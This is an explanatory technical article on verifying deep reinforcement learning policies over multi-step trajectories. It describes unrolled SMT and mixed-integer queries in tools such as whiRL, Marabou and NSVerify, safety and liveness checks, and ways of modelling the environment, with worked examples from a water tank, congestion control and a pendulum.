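# Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents and Recurrent Networks with Multi-Step SMT Queries

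## Policies, trajectories and solver queries

Formal verification of a reinforcement learning policy means proving a claim about how a trained neural network will behave over a series of decisions, or finding a counterexample. The network might set the rate at which a computer sends data, pick the resolution for the next few seconds of a video, or steer a robot. Each decision changes the network's surroundings and therefore its next input, so the claims usually concern a whole trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions that follows from a starting point. Unlike testing, which covers only the trajectories that were run, a proof covers every trajectory that fits a stated description, even if there are infinitely many.

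The approach combines two older lines of work, neural network verification and model checking. Verification researchers had built solvers that decide whether any input to a network can produce a given kind of output. Model checking, a branch of computer science that studies how systems move from state to state, provided a way to describe behaviour over time. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues combined the two in a tool named whiRL and tried it on three networked systems (*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, 2021). Amir, Schapira and Katz then extended whiRL to prove properties of runs with no fixed end (*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

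### From a network to a policy

A feedforward neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in earlier layers and adds a constant, its bias. Neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, then apply an activation function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards.

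Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and one output. For the input (1, 1) the calculation runs as follows:

- First hidden layer: ReLU(1·1 + 2·1 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5·1 + 1·1 + 2) = ReLU(−2) = 0.
- Second hidden layer: ReLU(−2·4 + 1) = ReLU(−7) = 0 and ReLU(3·4 − 3) = 9.
- Output: −2·9 = −18.

A neuron with value 0 adds nothing to the next layer, which is why only one term survives in each of the later sums.

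Reinforcement learning trains an agent to make a sequence of decisions. At each time step t, the agent observes a state s_t of its environment, takes an action a_t and receives a numerical reward r_t. The goal is to find a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, that maximizes the expected sum of γ^t · r_t over time. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), the policy is a neural network. After training, the reward is no longer used, and the agent and environment interact in a loop. The network maps an observation to an action, the environment responds, and the response shapes the next observation.

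Verification starts from this finished loop and checks for something that training does not directly aim at. The training objective is an average, so a policy can score very well while failing badly in a rare situation.

### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output. The solver checks whether some input x satisfies P while the output N(x) satisfies Q. By convention, Q describes the opposite of what the designer wants, so such an input is a violation. If the solver finds one, it returns SAT (satisfiable) and the input, which anyone can run through the network to confirm the failure. If it returns UNSAT, the requirement holds for every input that satisfies P.

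Suppose the designer of the toy network wants its output to be positive for every input. Then P is "true", Q is "output ≤ 0", and a solver can return SAT with the input (1, 1), which gives −18. An UNSAT answer applies only to inputs that satisfy P, and if no input satisfies P, the answer is UNSAT whatever the network does.

The weighted sums are easy to handle, because standard methods such as the simplex algorithm efficiently decide whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. The ReLUs are harder, because the graph of max(0, x) bends at 0. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers can hold, and an SMT-based network verifier such as Marabou handles the bend by splitting each ReLU into two cases. Either the ReLU is active, with a non-negative input that passes through unchanged, or it is inactive, with a negative input and an output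 of 0. Once the solver has fixed a case for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain. In the toy network, the input (1, 1) belongs to the case in which only the first neuron of the first hidden layer and the second neuron of the second are active. This case applies wherever 5x₁ − x₂ > 2 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 0, and the output there is −6x₁ − 12x₂. That output is never positive in this region, so every point in the region is a counterexample. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ such cases, so the toy network, with four ReLUs, has 16.

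Most of the engineering goes into avoiding a search through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method by letting a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations step by step and splits into cases only when repeated repairs of the same ReLU have failed. It also derives bounds as it runs, and a ReLU whose input must be positive in any solution is active and needs no split. Reluplex was tested on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 300 ReLUs each. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in a comparison with a four-hour limit, while the general-purpose SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none.

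Marabou began as a re-implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that first propagates bounds through the constraints, which turns some ReLUs into linear equations before the search begins. Its default search procedure, DeepSoI, adds up how far the current assignment violates the remaining ReLU constraints and tries to reduce that total to zero. When it must split on a ReLU, it picks the one with the largest estimated effect on the total. Marabou can also write a certificate for an UNSAT answer, which a separate program then checks. This is useful because an UNSAT answer, unlike a SAT answer, comes with no example to test. Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu benchmarks.

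The exponential worst case reflects the difficulty of the problem itself. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a solution is easy to check, but no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The problem is hard because ReLUs can imitate logic. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network built from such pieces can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether a set of three-part "or" conditions can all be true at once. Katz and colleagues gave the original proof along these lines.

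Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the result but found gaps in both halves of the proof. One half relied on guessing a suitable input without showing that such an input can be written down compactly, and the other had a problem in how it forced real-valued inputs to behave like 0s and 1s. They repaired the first gap by guessing whether each ReLU is active or inactive and then solving one linear program. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. For any fixed cap on the number of ReLUs, however, it can be solved in polynomial time. The number of ReLUs therefore matters most for running time, and it grows with the length of the trajectory because a query about several decisions contains one copy of the network for each.

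### Transition systems, safety and liveness

Stating a claim about a trajectory requires a description of how the system moves. In congestion control, for example, many senders share the links of the Internet. If they send too fast, packets arrive late or get lost, and if they send too slowly, capacity goes unused. Aurora, a DRL congestion controller, uses a neural network to adjust the rate of one sender. Its inputs are statistics on the sender's most recent rate choices, such as packet delay and loss. A positive output raises the rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

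A transition system consists of a set of states S, a set of initial states I, and a transition relation T. Eliyahu and colleagues take the states to be the possible inputs of the policy, so for Aurora a state is one possible record of recent statistics. They let I contain every state because a congestion controller should work from any starting point, such as just after a route has changed. The relation T(x, x′) holds if the policy's action in state x, followed by some response of the environment, can lead to state x′. The policy is deterministic, but the network traffic may respond in many ways, so a state usually has many successors. For Aurora, x′ is x with the oldest entry dropped and a new one added. A run of the system is a sequence of states x₁, x₂, … that begins in I and in which T links each state to the next.

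A safety property requires that the system never reach a bad state. For example, it might require a congestion controller to lower its rate whenever its recent record shows heavy packet loss. The bad states are then those in which losses are heavy and the controller's output is zero or positive. A violation is a finite run from an initial state to a bad one.

Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. For example, if conditions stay excellent, the controller must at some point raise its rate. A finite run without an increase is not enough to show a violation, because the increase might come at the next step. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore look for a run that visits no good state and returns to a state it has already visited, since the system could repeat that loop forever. Amir and colleagues use a somewhat stronger definition, under which good states must keep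 recurring in every infinite run, so a policy that raised its rate only once would also fail.

### Why checking single decisions is not enough

A query about a single decision cannot distinguish an acceptable choice from a persistent fault, as the liveness example shows. A controller can acceptably keep its rate unchanged for one step on an uncongested link, but repeating that choice for an hour wastes most of the link's capacity. Eliyahu and colleagues give a similar example from video streaming, where one low-resolution chunk over a fast connection might not matter much, but a player that never moves up to a better resolution has a serious fault. A query that forbids the single low-resolution chunk rejects acceptable policies, and one that permits it fails to catch the faulty ones.

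Errors can also build up across steps. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy may be robust to small disturbances at each step taken separately and still end in an unsafe state after many steps. Most of the methods in their taxonomy are still step-wise, meaning that they analyse one evaluation of the policy at a time, and only three entries are marked as multi-step. Multi-step analysis is less common because it must also model the environment and gets harder as the horizon grows. The survey lists Marabou as step-wise, which is fair because the solver has no built-in representation of time. Tools such as whiRL encode the sequence of decisions in the query.

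Running the policy in a simulator exercises whole trajectories and often exposes faults, but it cannot show that none remain. Learned controllers may also face conditions in deployment that differ from those in training. Developers have, for example, trained congestion control policies on synthetic network conditions and then expected them to cope with the real Internet, where routes change and new traffic appears without notice. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees about generalisation in machine learning require training and deployment to draw on the same conditions, which they do not here.

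### Why networked systems came first

The three systems that Eliyahu and colleagues verified are small by almost any standard, and they list the sizes of the networks:

| System | Task | What the policy decides | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Internet congestion control | Raise, keep or lower the sending rate | 48 |
| Pensieve | Adaptive video streaming | Resolution of the next chunk of video | 384 |
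| DeepRM | Job scheduling in a compute cluster | Which waiting job to start, or to wait | 20 |

They attribute the networks' small sizes to the inputs. An image classifier receives raw pixels and needs many layers to extract useful information. The version of Aurora they verified receives 30 numbers, three statistics for each of the last ten rate choices. Experts had already picked those statistics because they matter for congestion, so a modest network is enough.

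Inputs with a plain meaning also make it possible to write down the requirement. "Latency is close to its minimum and no packets are lost" translates directly into bounds on Aurora's inputs, whereas nobody can write "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a short list of inequalities over pixels. Such inputs also make the transition relation manageable, since most of the next state is a shifted copy of the current one. DeepRM fits this description a little less well because its input is a sizeable grid showing how the cluster's resources are allocated and what the waiting jobs need, though each part of the grid still has a clear interpretation.

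The choice of targets also depended on what solvers could handle. The same list of learned systems includes NeuroCuts, a packet classifier with 1,024 neurons, and NEO, a database query optimiser with about 1,500. Solvers could handle a single decision by either system, since Eliyahu and colleagues put the limit of 2021 verifiers at tens of thousands of neurons. But a query over ten consecutive decisions by NEO would already contain about 15,000 neurons, compared with 480 for the same number of decisions by Aurora.

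## Unrolling a policy into one query

To check a run of several decisions, whiRL combines copies of the policy, one for each time step, into a single network and adds constraints that link the copies. This is called unrolling. Marabou can process the resulting network and its constraints like any other query. The number of consecutive states in the query is its horizon, k.

### The k-copy encoding

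To check runs of k states, whiRL builds the query in five steps:

1. Make k copies of the policy, all with the same weights and biases. Together they form one wide network with k times as many inputs, outputs and ReLUs.
2. Let the inputs of the first copy stand for the first state x₁, those of the second copy for x₂, and so on. The output of copy i is then the policy's action in state xᵢ.
3. Require x₁ to be an initial state, I(x₁).
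4. Require each state to be a possible successor of the one before it, so that T(x₁, x₂), T(x₂, x₃) and so on up to T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) all hold.
5. Add a description of the violation, for example that at least one of the k states is bad.

Steps 3 and 4 supply the condition P of an ordinary verification query, and step 5 supplies Q. A query with k states has k − 1 transitions, so a query with k = 1 checks a single decision.

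The solver searches for values of all k states at once instead of simulating the run forward from x₁, so it may assign the last state before the first. It also chooses the environment's responses, so an UNSAT answer holds for every response that T permits. A SAT answer contains a complete run, with the state and action at each step.

Eliyahu and colleagues demonstrate the encoding on their toy network, the one with two inputs, four ReLUs and one output. They add a simple environment. When the output is positive, both inputs rise by at most 1/2, and otherwise both fall by at most 1/2. The inputs always stay between −1 and 1. The requirement is that the output stays below 10, and the horizon is k = 3, so the unrolled network has six inputs, three outputs and twelve ReLUs. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the inputs of copy i and yᵢ is its output, P consists of these conditions:

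- aᵢ and bᵢ lie between −1 and 1, for i = 1, 2, 3.
- If yᵢ > 0, then aᵢ ≤ aᵢ₊₁ ≤ aᵢ + 1/2, and likewise for b, for i = 1, 2.
- If yᵢ ≤ 0, then aᵢ − 1/2 ≤ aᵢ₊₁ ≤ aᵢ, and likewise for b, for i = 1, 2.

Q is "y₁ ≥ 10 or y₂ ≥ 10 or y₃ ≥ 10". There is no separate condition for I because the run may start anywhere in the range. (The published formula numbers the six inputs consecutively and links each one to the next, which would tie together two inputs of the same copy, but the intended meaning is clear from the surrounding text.) This requirement can be proved without unrolling, using a query with one copy, because the toy network's output is below 10 for every pair of inputs between −1 and 1.

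### Constraints that refer to earlier outputs

P is supposed to describe inputs, but the second and third conditions in the list have to include the output yᵢ because the next state depends on the action the policy has just taken. The verifier must therefore accept input constraints that refer to the outputs of earlier copies. A tool that accepts only a range for each input cannot express them. Marabou can, because its inputs and outputs are all variables in the same system of constraints, and Eliyahu and colleagues note that many other verifiers can too.

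whiRL's users should write I, T and the violation as linear or piecewise-linear constraints, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", because almost all network verifiers are limited to these. A rule that multiplies two unknown quantities does not fit this form. If a solver accepts only lists of conditions that must all hold, the user can remove the "or" in Q by replacing the query with k separate ones, each placing the violation at a different position in the run. If every state has a successor, the query for position i needs only the first i copies.

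Some transition relations make the unrolled query easier to solve than its size suggests. In Aurora, each new state repeats 27 of the previous state's 30 numbers, so a query with ten states has 300 input variables, but at most 57 of them are free. The next section covers how to choose T when the environment is harder to describe.

### Safety: is some state bad?

If B(x) holds exactly when x is a bad state, Eliyahu and colleagues write the query for a safety property as follows:

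∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

In words, there is a run of k states that begins in an initial state, follows the transition relation at every step, and contains at least one bad state. Searching for violations among runs of limited length is called bounded model checking (BMC).

A water tank gives a small example. Let x be the water level, which starts at 0. At each step the policy drains whatever stands above 0.5, and then an amount d between 0 and 0.4 flows in. The policy is a network with a single neuron, N(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the next level is

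x′ = x − ReLU(x − 0.5) + d, with 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.4.

The environment chooses d afresh at every step. The highest level it can produce rises from 0 to 0.4 and then to 0.8, since the policy drains nothing until the level passes 0.5. From 0.8 the policy drains 0.3, which leaves 0.5, and the next inflow can raise the level to 0.9. From 0.9 it drains 0.4, which again leaves 0.5, so the maximum stays at 0.9 from then on. Here are the answers for two different definitions of a bad state:

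| k | Highest possible level in state k | Bad state: x ≥ 0.85 | Bad state: x ≥ 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| 2 | 0.4 | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| 3 | 0.8 | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| 4 | 0.9 | SAT | UNSAT |
| 5 | 0.9 | SAT | UNSAT |

When the bad states are those with x ≥ 0.85 and k = 3, the solver needs no case split. Neither x₁ nor x₂ can exceed 0.4, so the ReLUs in the first two copies are inactive and x₃ is the sum of two inflows, at most 0.8. At k = 4 the third ReLU matters because x₃ can lie on either side of 0.5. If that ReLU is active, x₄ equals 0.5 plus the third inflow, and any inflow of at least 0.35 produces a bad state. One counterexample is the run 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, which a check that stopped at k = 3 would miss.

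For x ≥ 1 and k = 4, neither case of the third ReLU can satisfy the query. If it is inactive, x₃ is at most 0.5 and x₄ at most 0.9. If it is active, x₄ is again at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The unrolled query rules out a level of 1 because it keeps the link between the water level and the amount drained. A cruder method might carry only a range from step to step. It would combine x₃ ≤ 0.8 with a drain of at least 0 and an inflow of at most 0.4 to get x₄ ≤ 1.2, which is too loose to rule out a level of 1. Marzari and colleagues report the same weakness in more refined methods that propagate approximate sets of reachable states, where the approximations become more conservative as the horizon grows.

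The query for x ≥ 1 is UNSAT at k = 5, k = 50 and every other horizon, but each result covers only the first k states, so the result for k = 50 does not rule out a violation at step 51. A person can see that the level is always safe, because x − ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5 and the next level is therefore at most 0.9. This argument applies to any single transition, wherever it occurs, so it covers runs of every length. Amir and colleagues later added k-induction to whiRL to obtain proofs of this kind.

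Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and increasing it as time allows. As long as every state has a successor, a violation found at one k also counts at every larger k, because the run can continue. A small k also takes much less computation to check. In the worst case, each extra copy of a network with n ReLUs multiplies the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs by 2ⁿ, so the toy network's 16 combinations become 4,096 at k = 3.

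### Liveness: is there a cycle without a good state?

For a liveness property, the query has to describe a loop that the system could repeat forever. If G(x) holds exactly when x is a good state, the query is:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

The run starts in an initial state, follows T and never visits a good state, and its last state equals an earlier one. Suppose the water in the tank must eventually reach 0.5. The solver can set the inflow to 0, which gives x₁ = x₂ = 0, so the query is SAT at k = 2. The designer decides whether this is a fault in the policy or a requirement that no policy could meet.

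Some violations never repeat a state. Suppose x starts at 1 and halves at every step, and the good states are those with x ≤ 0. The run 1, 1/2, 1/4, … never reaches a good state, so the property fails. But no two of its states are equal, so the cycle query is UNSAT at every k. This can happen only when there are infinitely many states, because an infinite run through a finite set must eventually repeat a state. Policies with real-valued inputs have infinitely many states. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their method cannot detect such violations.

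A counter in the state causes the same problem. One of the inputs to Pensieve, the video streaming policy, is the number of chunks left in the video, which drops by one with each decision. If state 3 has 20 chunks left, state 7 has 16, so the two states cannot be equal even if every other input is the same. Since no cycle is possible, the last part of the formula cannot be satisfied, and the query is UNSAT for every policy, even one that chooses the lowest resolution for the whole video.

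### Bounded liveness

Eliyahu and colleagues' solution is to drop the cycle and require only that the last part of the run contain no good state:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

The user fixes l in advance. States before xₗ may be good or not, but no state from xₗ to xₖ may be good. They call this bounded liveness. It is not a true liveness property, because a finite run can violate it. It also does not fit their definition of a safety property, because the violation is a series of unwanted states rather than a single bad one.

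A SAT answer to the bounded query is weaker evidence than a cycle, because the policy might recover at step k + 1. The choice of k therefore depends on how long a delay the application can tolerate. An UNSAT answer is stronger than it would be for the cycle query. With l = 1, it proves that every run of k states contains a good state, so every longer run does too. The halving example shows the difference between the two queries, since the bounded query is SAT at every k and returns the run 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

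One can also express a deadline as a safety property. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) consider the requirement that a scheduler start a job within a certain number of steps. They point out that each state can include the time since the scheduler last started a job. A state in which that time exceeds the limit is then bad, and the ordinary safety query applies. The designer has to maintain this extra variable through T.

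### Akintunde and colleagues' earlier encoding

Eliyahu and colleagues were not the first to copy a network once per time step. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, had already done it for feedforward ReLU agents, using mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) instead of an SMT solver. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU receives a variable δ that is either 0 or 1. If z is the weighted sum entering the ReLU and y is its output, the constraints are

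y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + Mδ, y ≤ M(1 − δ),

where M is a constant larger than any value z can take in either direction. Setting δ = 0 forces y = z, the active case, and δ = 1 forces y = 0, the inactive case. The solver's choice of δ thus corresponds to the case split in Marabou.

For a run of n steps, they use n copies of the network's constraints and n copies of the environment's. The environment's output state at each step is the network's input at the next. Further constraints place the first state in the initial set and the last in a target set. They prove that the program has a solution exactly when the system can reach the target after n steps. The run must end in the target set, whereas whiRL's safety query also detects bad states reached earlier. Their environment is also deterministic, so only the starting state can vary.

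Akintunde and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called NSVerify and tested it on a pendulum that a network was trained to hold upright. The network takes the angle and angular velocity as input and outputs a torque. The physics involves sine functions, which are not piecewise linear, so the team trained additional ReLU networks to approximate the non-linear parts. In one set of queries, the pendulum started with a lean of up to π/64 (just under 3 degrees) to one side and a velocity of 0 to 0.3 in the same direction. The team checked whether its angle could still be at least ε after n steps, for n up to 8.

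With ε = π/100, about 0.031, and n = 2, the answer was SAT. In the run the tool returned, the angle went from 0.049 to 0.045 to 0.037, so the network was moving the pendulum toward the vertical but needed more than two steps to get within ε. With more steps the answers became UNSAT, so the network brought the pendulum within ε of the vertical from every starting point in the set. These results hold for the approximated physics, and Akintunde and colleagues caution that the approximation matters more as the number of steps grows.

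They also proposed a way to check beyond the fixed horizon. If the set of states reachable in at most n steps equals the set reachable in at most n + 1, no later step can add a new state, so a check of n steps covers runs of any length. In the tank example, the reachable levels grow from 0 alone to the intervals [0, 0.4], [0, 0.8] and [0, 0.9], and then stop growing, so a level of 1 is impossible. However, comparing whole sets is much more demanding than getting one SAT or UNSAT answer, and the sets may never stop growing. If the rule for the tank were x′ = x/2 + d, the maximum level would go through 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and keep approaching 0.8 without reaching it.

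No formula can give a sufficient horizon k for every system. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, proved that it is undecidable whether such a system ever reaches a given condition, even if the environment is deterministic and all the functions are piecewise linear. In their proof, the system simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Two real numbers in the state store the tape contents to the left and right of the machine's current position, and the system reaches the target exactly when the machine halts. If a formula gave a sufficient k for every system, running the bounded check up to that k would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

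In response, they concentrated on faults that appear within a few steps of the start, which they call shallow bugs. They also gave the environment a finite set of possible responses at each step, so that runs branch, and searched the branches in parallel. For a bounded safety property, the search can stop as soon as it finds a violation in any branch.

### Verily and whiRL

Kazak and colleagues applied bounded model checking to learned networked systems in 2019 with a tool called Verily, which also uses Marabou. They describe it as, to their knowledge, the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning, although the pendulum work had unrolled a trained agent the year before. Their paper already contains the safety query and the cycle query, with E(x), the set of states that can follow x, in place of the relation T.

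Verily was multi-step in design, but its experiments were not really so. Kazak and colleagues set k = 2 throughout, and Eliyahu and colleagues later wrote that these checks "boil down to traditional one-shot DNN verification". The check of Custard, a congestion controller, shows why. The concern was that Custard might stay forever at a rate far below the capacity of a link that it had to itself. Kazak and colleagues looked for a state in which:

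- the sending rate has been constant throughout the recorded history and equals the rate at which packets arrive;
- there has been no packet loss, and latency has not changed;
- the network's output leaves the rate as it is.

If Custard is the only sender and the link has spare capacity, the next state can be identical to the current one, which gives a cycle with k = 2 and x₁ = x₂. Both copies of the network then receive the same input, so the liveness query needs only one copy, to check a single decision. Verily found no such state, and each query took about a minute. The result rules out a controller that stays in one state, but not one that moves between several low rates, which would require a longer cycle. Kazak and colleagues left larger values of k to future work.

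whiRL, the 2021 successor, ran queries with real sequences of decisions, up to k = 10 for Aurora. It also introduced bounded liveness. whiRL is a collection of Python scripts that take the trained network, the range of each input, I, T, the good or bad states and k, then build the unrolled query and pass it to Marabou. It requires a deterministic policy, a feedforward network and piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU. Many policies are trained to output probabilities and then pick an action at random, so they need modification before whiRL can check them.

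The encoding has changed little since. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, use the same k copies in a tool named Reinfier, but give users a small Python-like language, DRLP, for stating the constraints. In DRLP, x[i] stands for all the inputs of copy i and y[i] for its outputs. The rule that the inputs rise by at most 1/2 after a positive output becomes a single line:

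`Implies(y[i] > [0], x[i]+0.5 >= x[i+1] >= x[i])`

This avoids the numbering problem in the published toy example. To check liveness, whiRL searches for a cycle, whereas the formula of Yang and colleagues considers only runs in which no state repeats and requires a good action somewhere in each. This check would catch a failure such as the endless run of halving numbers, but it would miss a policy frozen in a single state, because the formula excludes that run when the state repeats at the first step.

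## Modelling how the environment responds

Eliyahu and colleagues describe the transition relation T as the most complex component for a whiRL user to define. The trained network fixes the policy's part of T exactly, but the user has to write the rest, which is a claim about what an Internet link or a pilot may do after the policy has acted. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such dynamics are "typically hard to pin down precisely". Most versions of T are therefore somewhat wrong, and the direction of the error determines which of the solver's answers still hold for the real system.

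### Too permissive or too strict

When Eliyahu and colleagues cannot write T exactly, they use an over-approximation, which every possible transition satisfies but some impossible ones may satisfy too. The solver's search then includes every real run, so an UNSAT answer also rules out a violation in the real system. A SAT answer is less certain because the run that comes with it may contain a transition that cannot occur, which would make it a spurious counterexample.

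A T that leaves out real transitions is an under-approximation. Any violation the solver finds is real, but an UNSAT answer may be a false proof, because a violation could depend on the missing transitions.

The water tank from the previous section shows both errors. Its level follows x′ = x − ReLU(x − 0.5) + d, where the true inflow d lies between 0 and 0.4. At most 0.5 remains after draining, so if T allows inflows up to D, the highest level in the model is 0.5 + D. These are the answers at k = 5 for three versions of T:

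| Inflow that T allows | Highest level | "x stays below 1" | "x stays below 0.85" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.7 | UNSAT, correct | UNSAT, a false proof |
| 0 to 0.4 (the truth) | 0.9 | UNSAT, correct | SAT, a real violation |
| 0 to 0.6 | 1.1 | SAT, spurious | SAT, though the run returned may be spurious |

Suppose an engineer is unsure about the inflow and allows up to 0.6. The solver can then return the run 0, 0.6, 1.1 as a counterexample to "x stays below 1". Both transitions need an inflow of 0.6, which the real pipe cannot deliver. The engineer can see this in the run, lower the limit and try again. Any limit below 0.5 is enough to prove the property, so T does not have to be exact. Rejecting one spurious run does not prove the property, since another violating run may be real.

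Now suppose the engineer recorded the inflow during a dry month, never saw more than 0.2, and used that as the limit. The solver then reports that the level stays below 0.85 at every horizon, while the real tank can go through 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. This mistake is harder to notice because an UNSAT answer comes with no run to inspect. In the extreme case, the constraints in T contradict each other, so no run of k states exists and every query is UNSAT. To check for such a contradiction, the engineer can remove the violation from the query and confirm that the answer becomes SAT.

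Proofs about more realistic systems have the same weakness. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) develops safety proofs for a neural network that drives a car in a straight line on a highway. It also reports a significant gap between the formal model and the case study's simulator. The agent can behave unsafely when the simulated traffic violates the model's assumptions.

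### Sliding windows

For some policies, most of T is easy to write exactly. Aurora's input is a sliding window over its last ten observations, so if the current state is (v₁, v₂, …, v₁₀), the next state is (v₂, v₃, …, v₁₁). Eliyahu and colleagues call such inputs history buffers, and whiRL has a built-in way to describe them.

The shift is expressed as equalities between the inputs of neighbouring copies, the simplest kind of constraint. With a window of t observations, a run of k states is a single series of t + k − 1 observations, and copy i of the network takes observations i to i + t − 1 as input. For Aurora with k = 10, the series has 19 observations of three numbers each, which gives the 57 free inputs in the previous section.

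The window also limits the cycles that a liveness query has to search. If the system returns to the same state after two steps, the history in that state must alternate between two observations (a, b, a, b and so on). In a three-step cycle, the history must repeat every three observations. The solver therefore has to find values for two or three observations rather than ten.

All the uncertainty about the environment is in the newest observation, which Amir and colleagues describe as the statistics that follow the policy's latest rate change. T has no formula for how packet loss or delay depends on that change, so the new statistics can take any values the query allows. An UNSAT answer therefore holds whatever the other traffic on the link does, but a SAT answer may contain a series of delays and losses that no real link would produce.

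### Products of variables

Pensieve, the video streaming policy, receives the download time and throughput of each recent chunk of video. Their product is the chunk's size, so encoding this relationship would break the rule against multiplying two unknown quantities.

Eliyahu and colleagues got around this by fixing one of the two coupled inputs in their queries. With the download time fixed at 2 seconds, for example, the size is twice the throughput, which is a linear relation. But an UNSAT answer then covers only runs with that download time, and separate queries for 2, 3 and 4 seconds would still leave out every value in between. Eliyahu and colleagues advise designers to avoid tightly coupled inputs where they can, since one of the two is often redundant.

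Another option is to keep the whole range of download times and replace the product of download time and throughput with bounds. If the download time is between 2 and 3 seconds and the throughput is r, the chunk size s satisfies 2r ≤ s ≤ 3r. These constraints are linear and allow every possible combination, so UNSAT answers remain valid. They also allow impossible combinations, because at r = 4 the size can be anything from 8 to 12 whatever the download time. Splitting the range into 2 to 2.5 and 2.5 to 3 seconds and running a query for each half tightens the bounds.

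### Nonlinear physics

The motion of a physical system often involves squares, sines and other curves. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, replace each curve with two piecewise-linear bounds, one above and one below. Their running example is a pendulum that a motor has to hold upright. If θ is its angle, ω its angular velocity, u the torque chosen by the policy and Δ the length of a time step, the next state is

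θ′ = θ + Δ·ω

ω′ = ω + Δ·((g/ℓ)·sin θ + u/(mℓ²)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, ℓ the length of the pendulum and m its mass. The only nonlinear part is sin θ. OVERT introduces a new variable v for it and replaces the equation v = sin θ with L(θ) ≤ v ≤ U(θ), where L and U are piecewise linear.

OVERT first breaks longer formulas into small steps. For example, it turns sin(x² + y − log z) into separate equations for x², log z, the sum inside the brackets and the sine of that sum. Each nonlinear equation then has only one input, so it needs only one pair of bounds. OVERT also breaks up products by rewriting x·y as exp(log x + log y). This only works when both numbers are positive, so OVERT rescales the variables first.

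The graph of x² is a simpler example of how the bounds work. It bends upward, so it lies below any chord (a straight line between two of its points) and above any tangent. Between x = 0 and x = 2, a single chord gives the upper bound 2x, which is 1 too high at x = 1. Two chords that meet at x = 1 reduce the largest error to 1/4. Sidrane and colleagues place the breakpoints to minimize the area between the bound and the curve. For chords above an upward-bending curve, this means the slope of the curve at each breakpoint must equal the slope of the line joining the breakpoints on either side. For x² between 0 and 2, this puts the breakpoint at x = 1. Where a curve bends downward, tangents provide the upper bound and chords the lower one. OVERT also moves every bound slightly outward so that rounding errors cannot make it invalid.

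Tighter bounds produce fewer spurious counterexamples but make the queries harder to solve. Each additional piece in a bound adds a bend at every time step, and the solver may have to split on each bend as it would on a ReLU. Sidrane and colleagues first tried Reluplex on these queries, then switched to mixed-integer programming, which was faster. The bounds are valid only over a limited range, so OVERT estimates which states the system can be in before each step and builds new bounds for that range.

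*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) continues this line of work with an algorithm called OvertPoly, which encloses each part of the transition function in a bounding set and encodes these sets and the policy as mixed-integer programs. It then solves these programs at each time step to compute a set that contains every possible next state.

### Learned models of the environment

A designer can also train a second neural network to predict the next state, as Akintunde and colleagues did in 2018 for the non-linear parts of their pendulum. A ReLU network fits easily into an unrolled query, but its predictions are a little too high in some places and too low in others, so the model is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. Sidrane and colleagues point out that a proof about such a model is not a sound proof about the original system. A counterexample may not carry over either.

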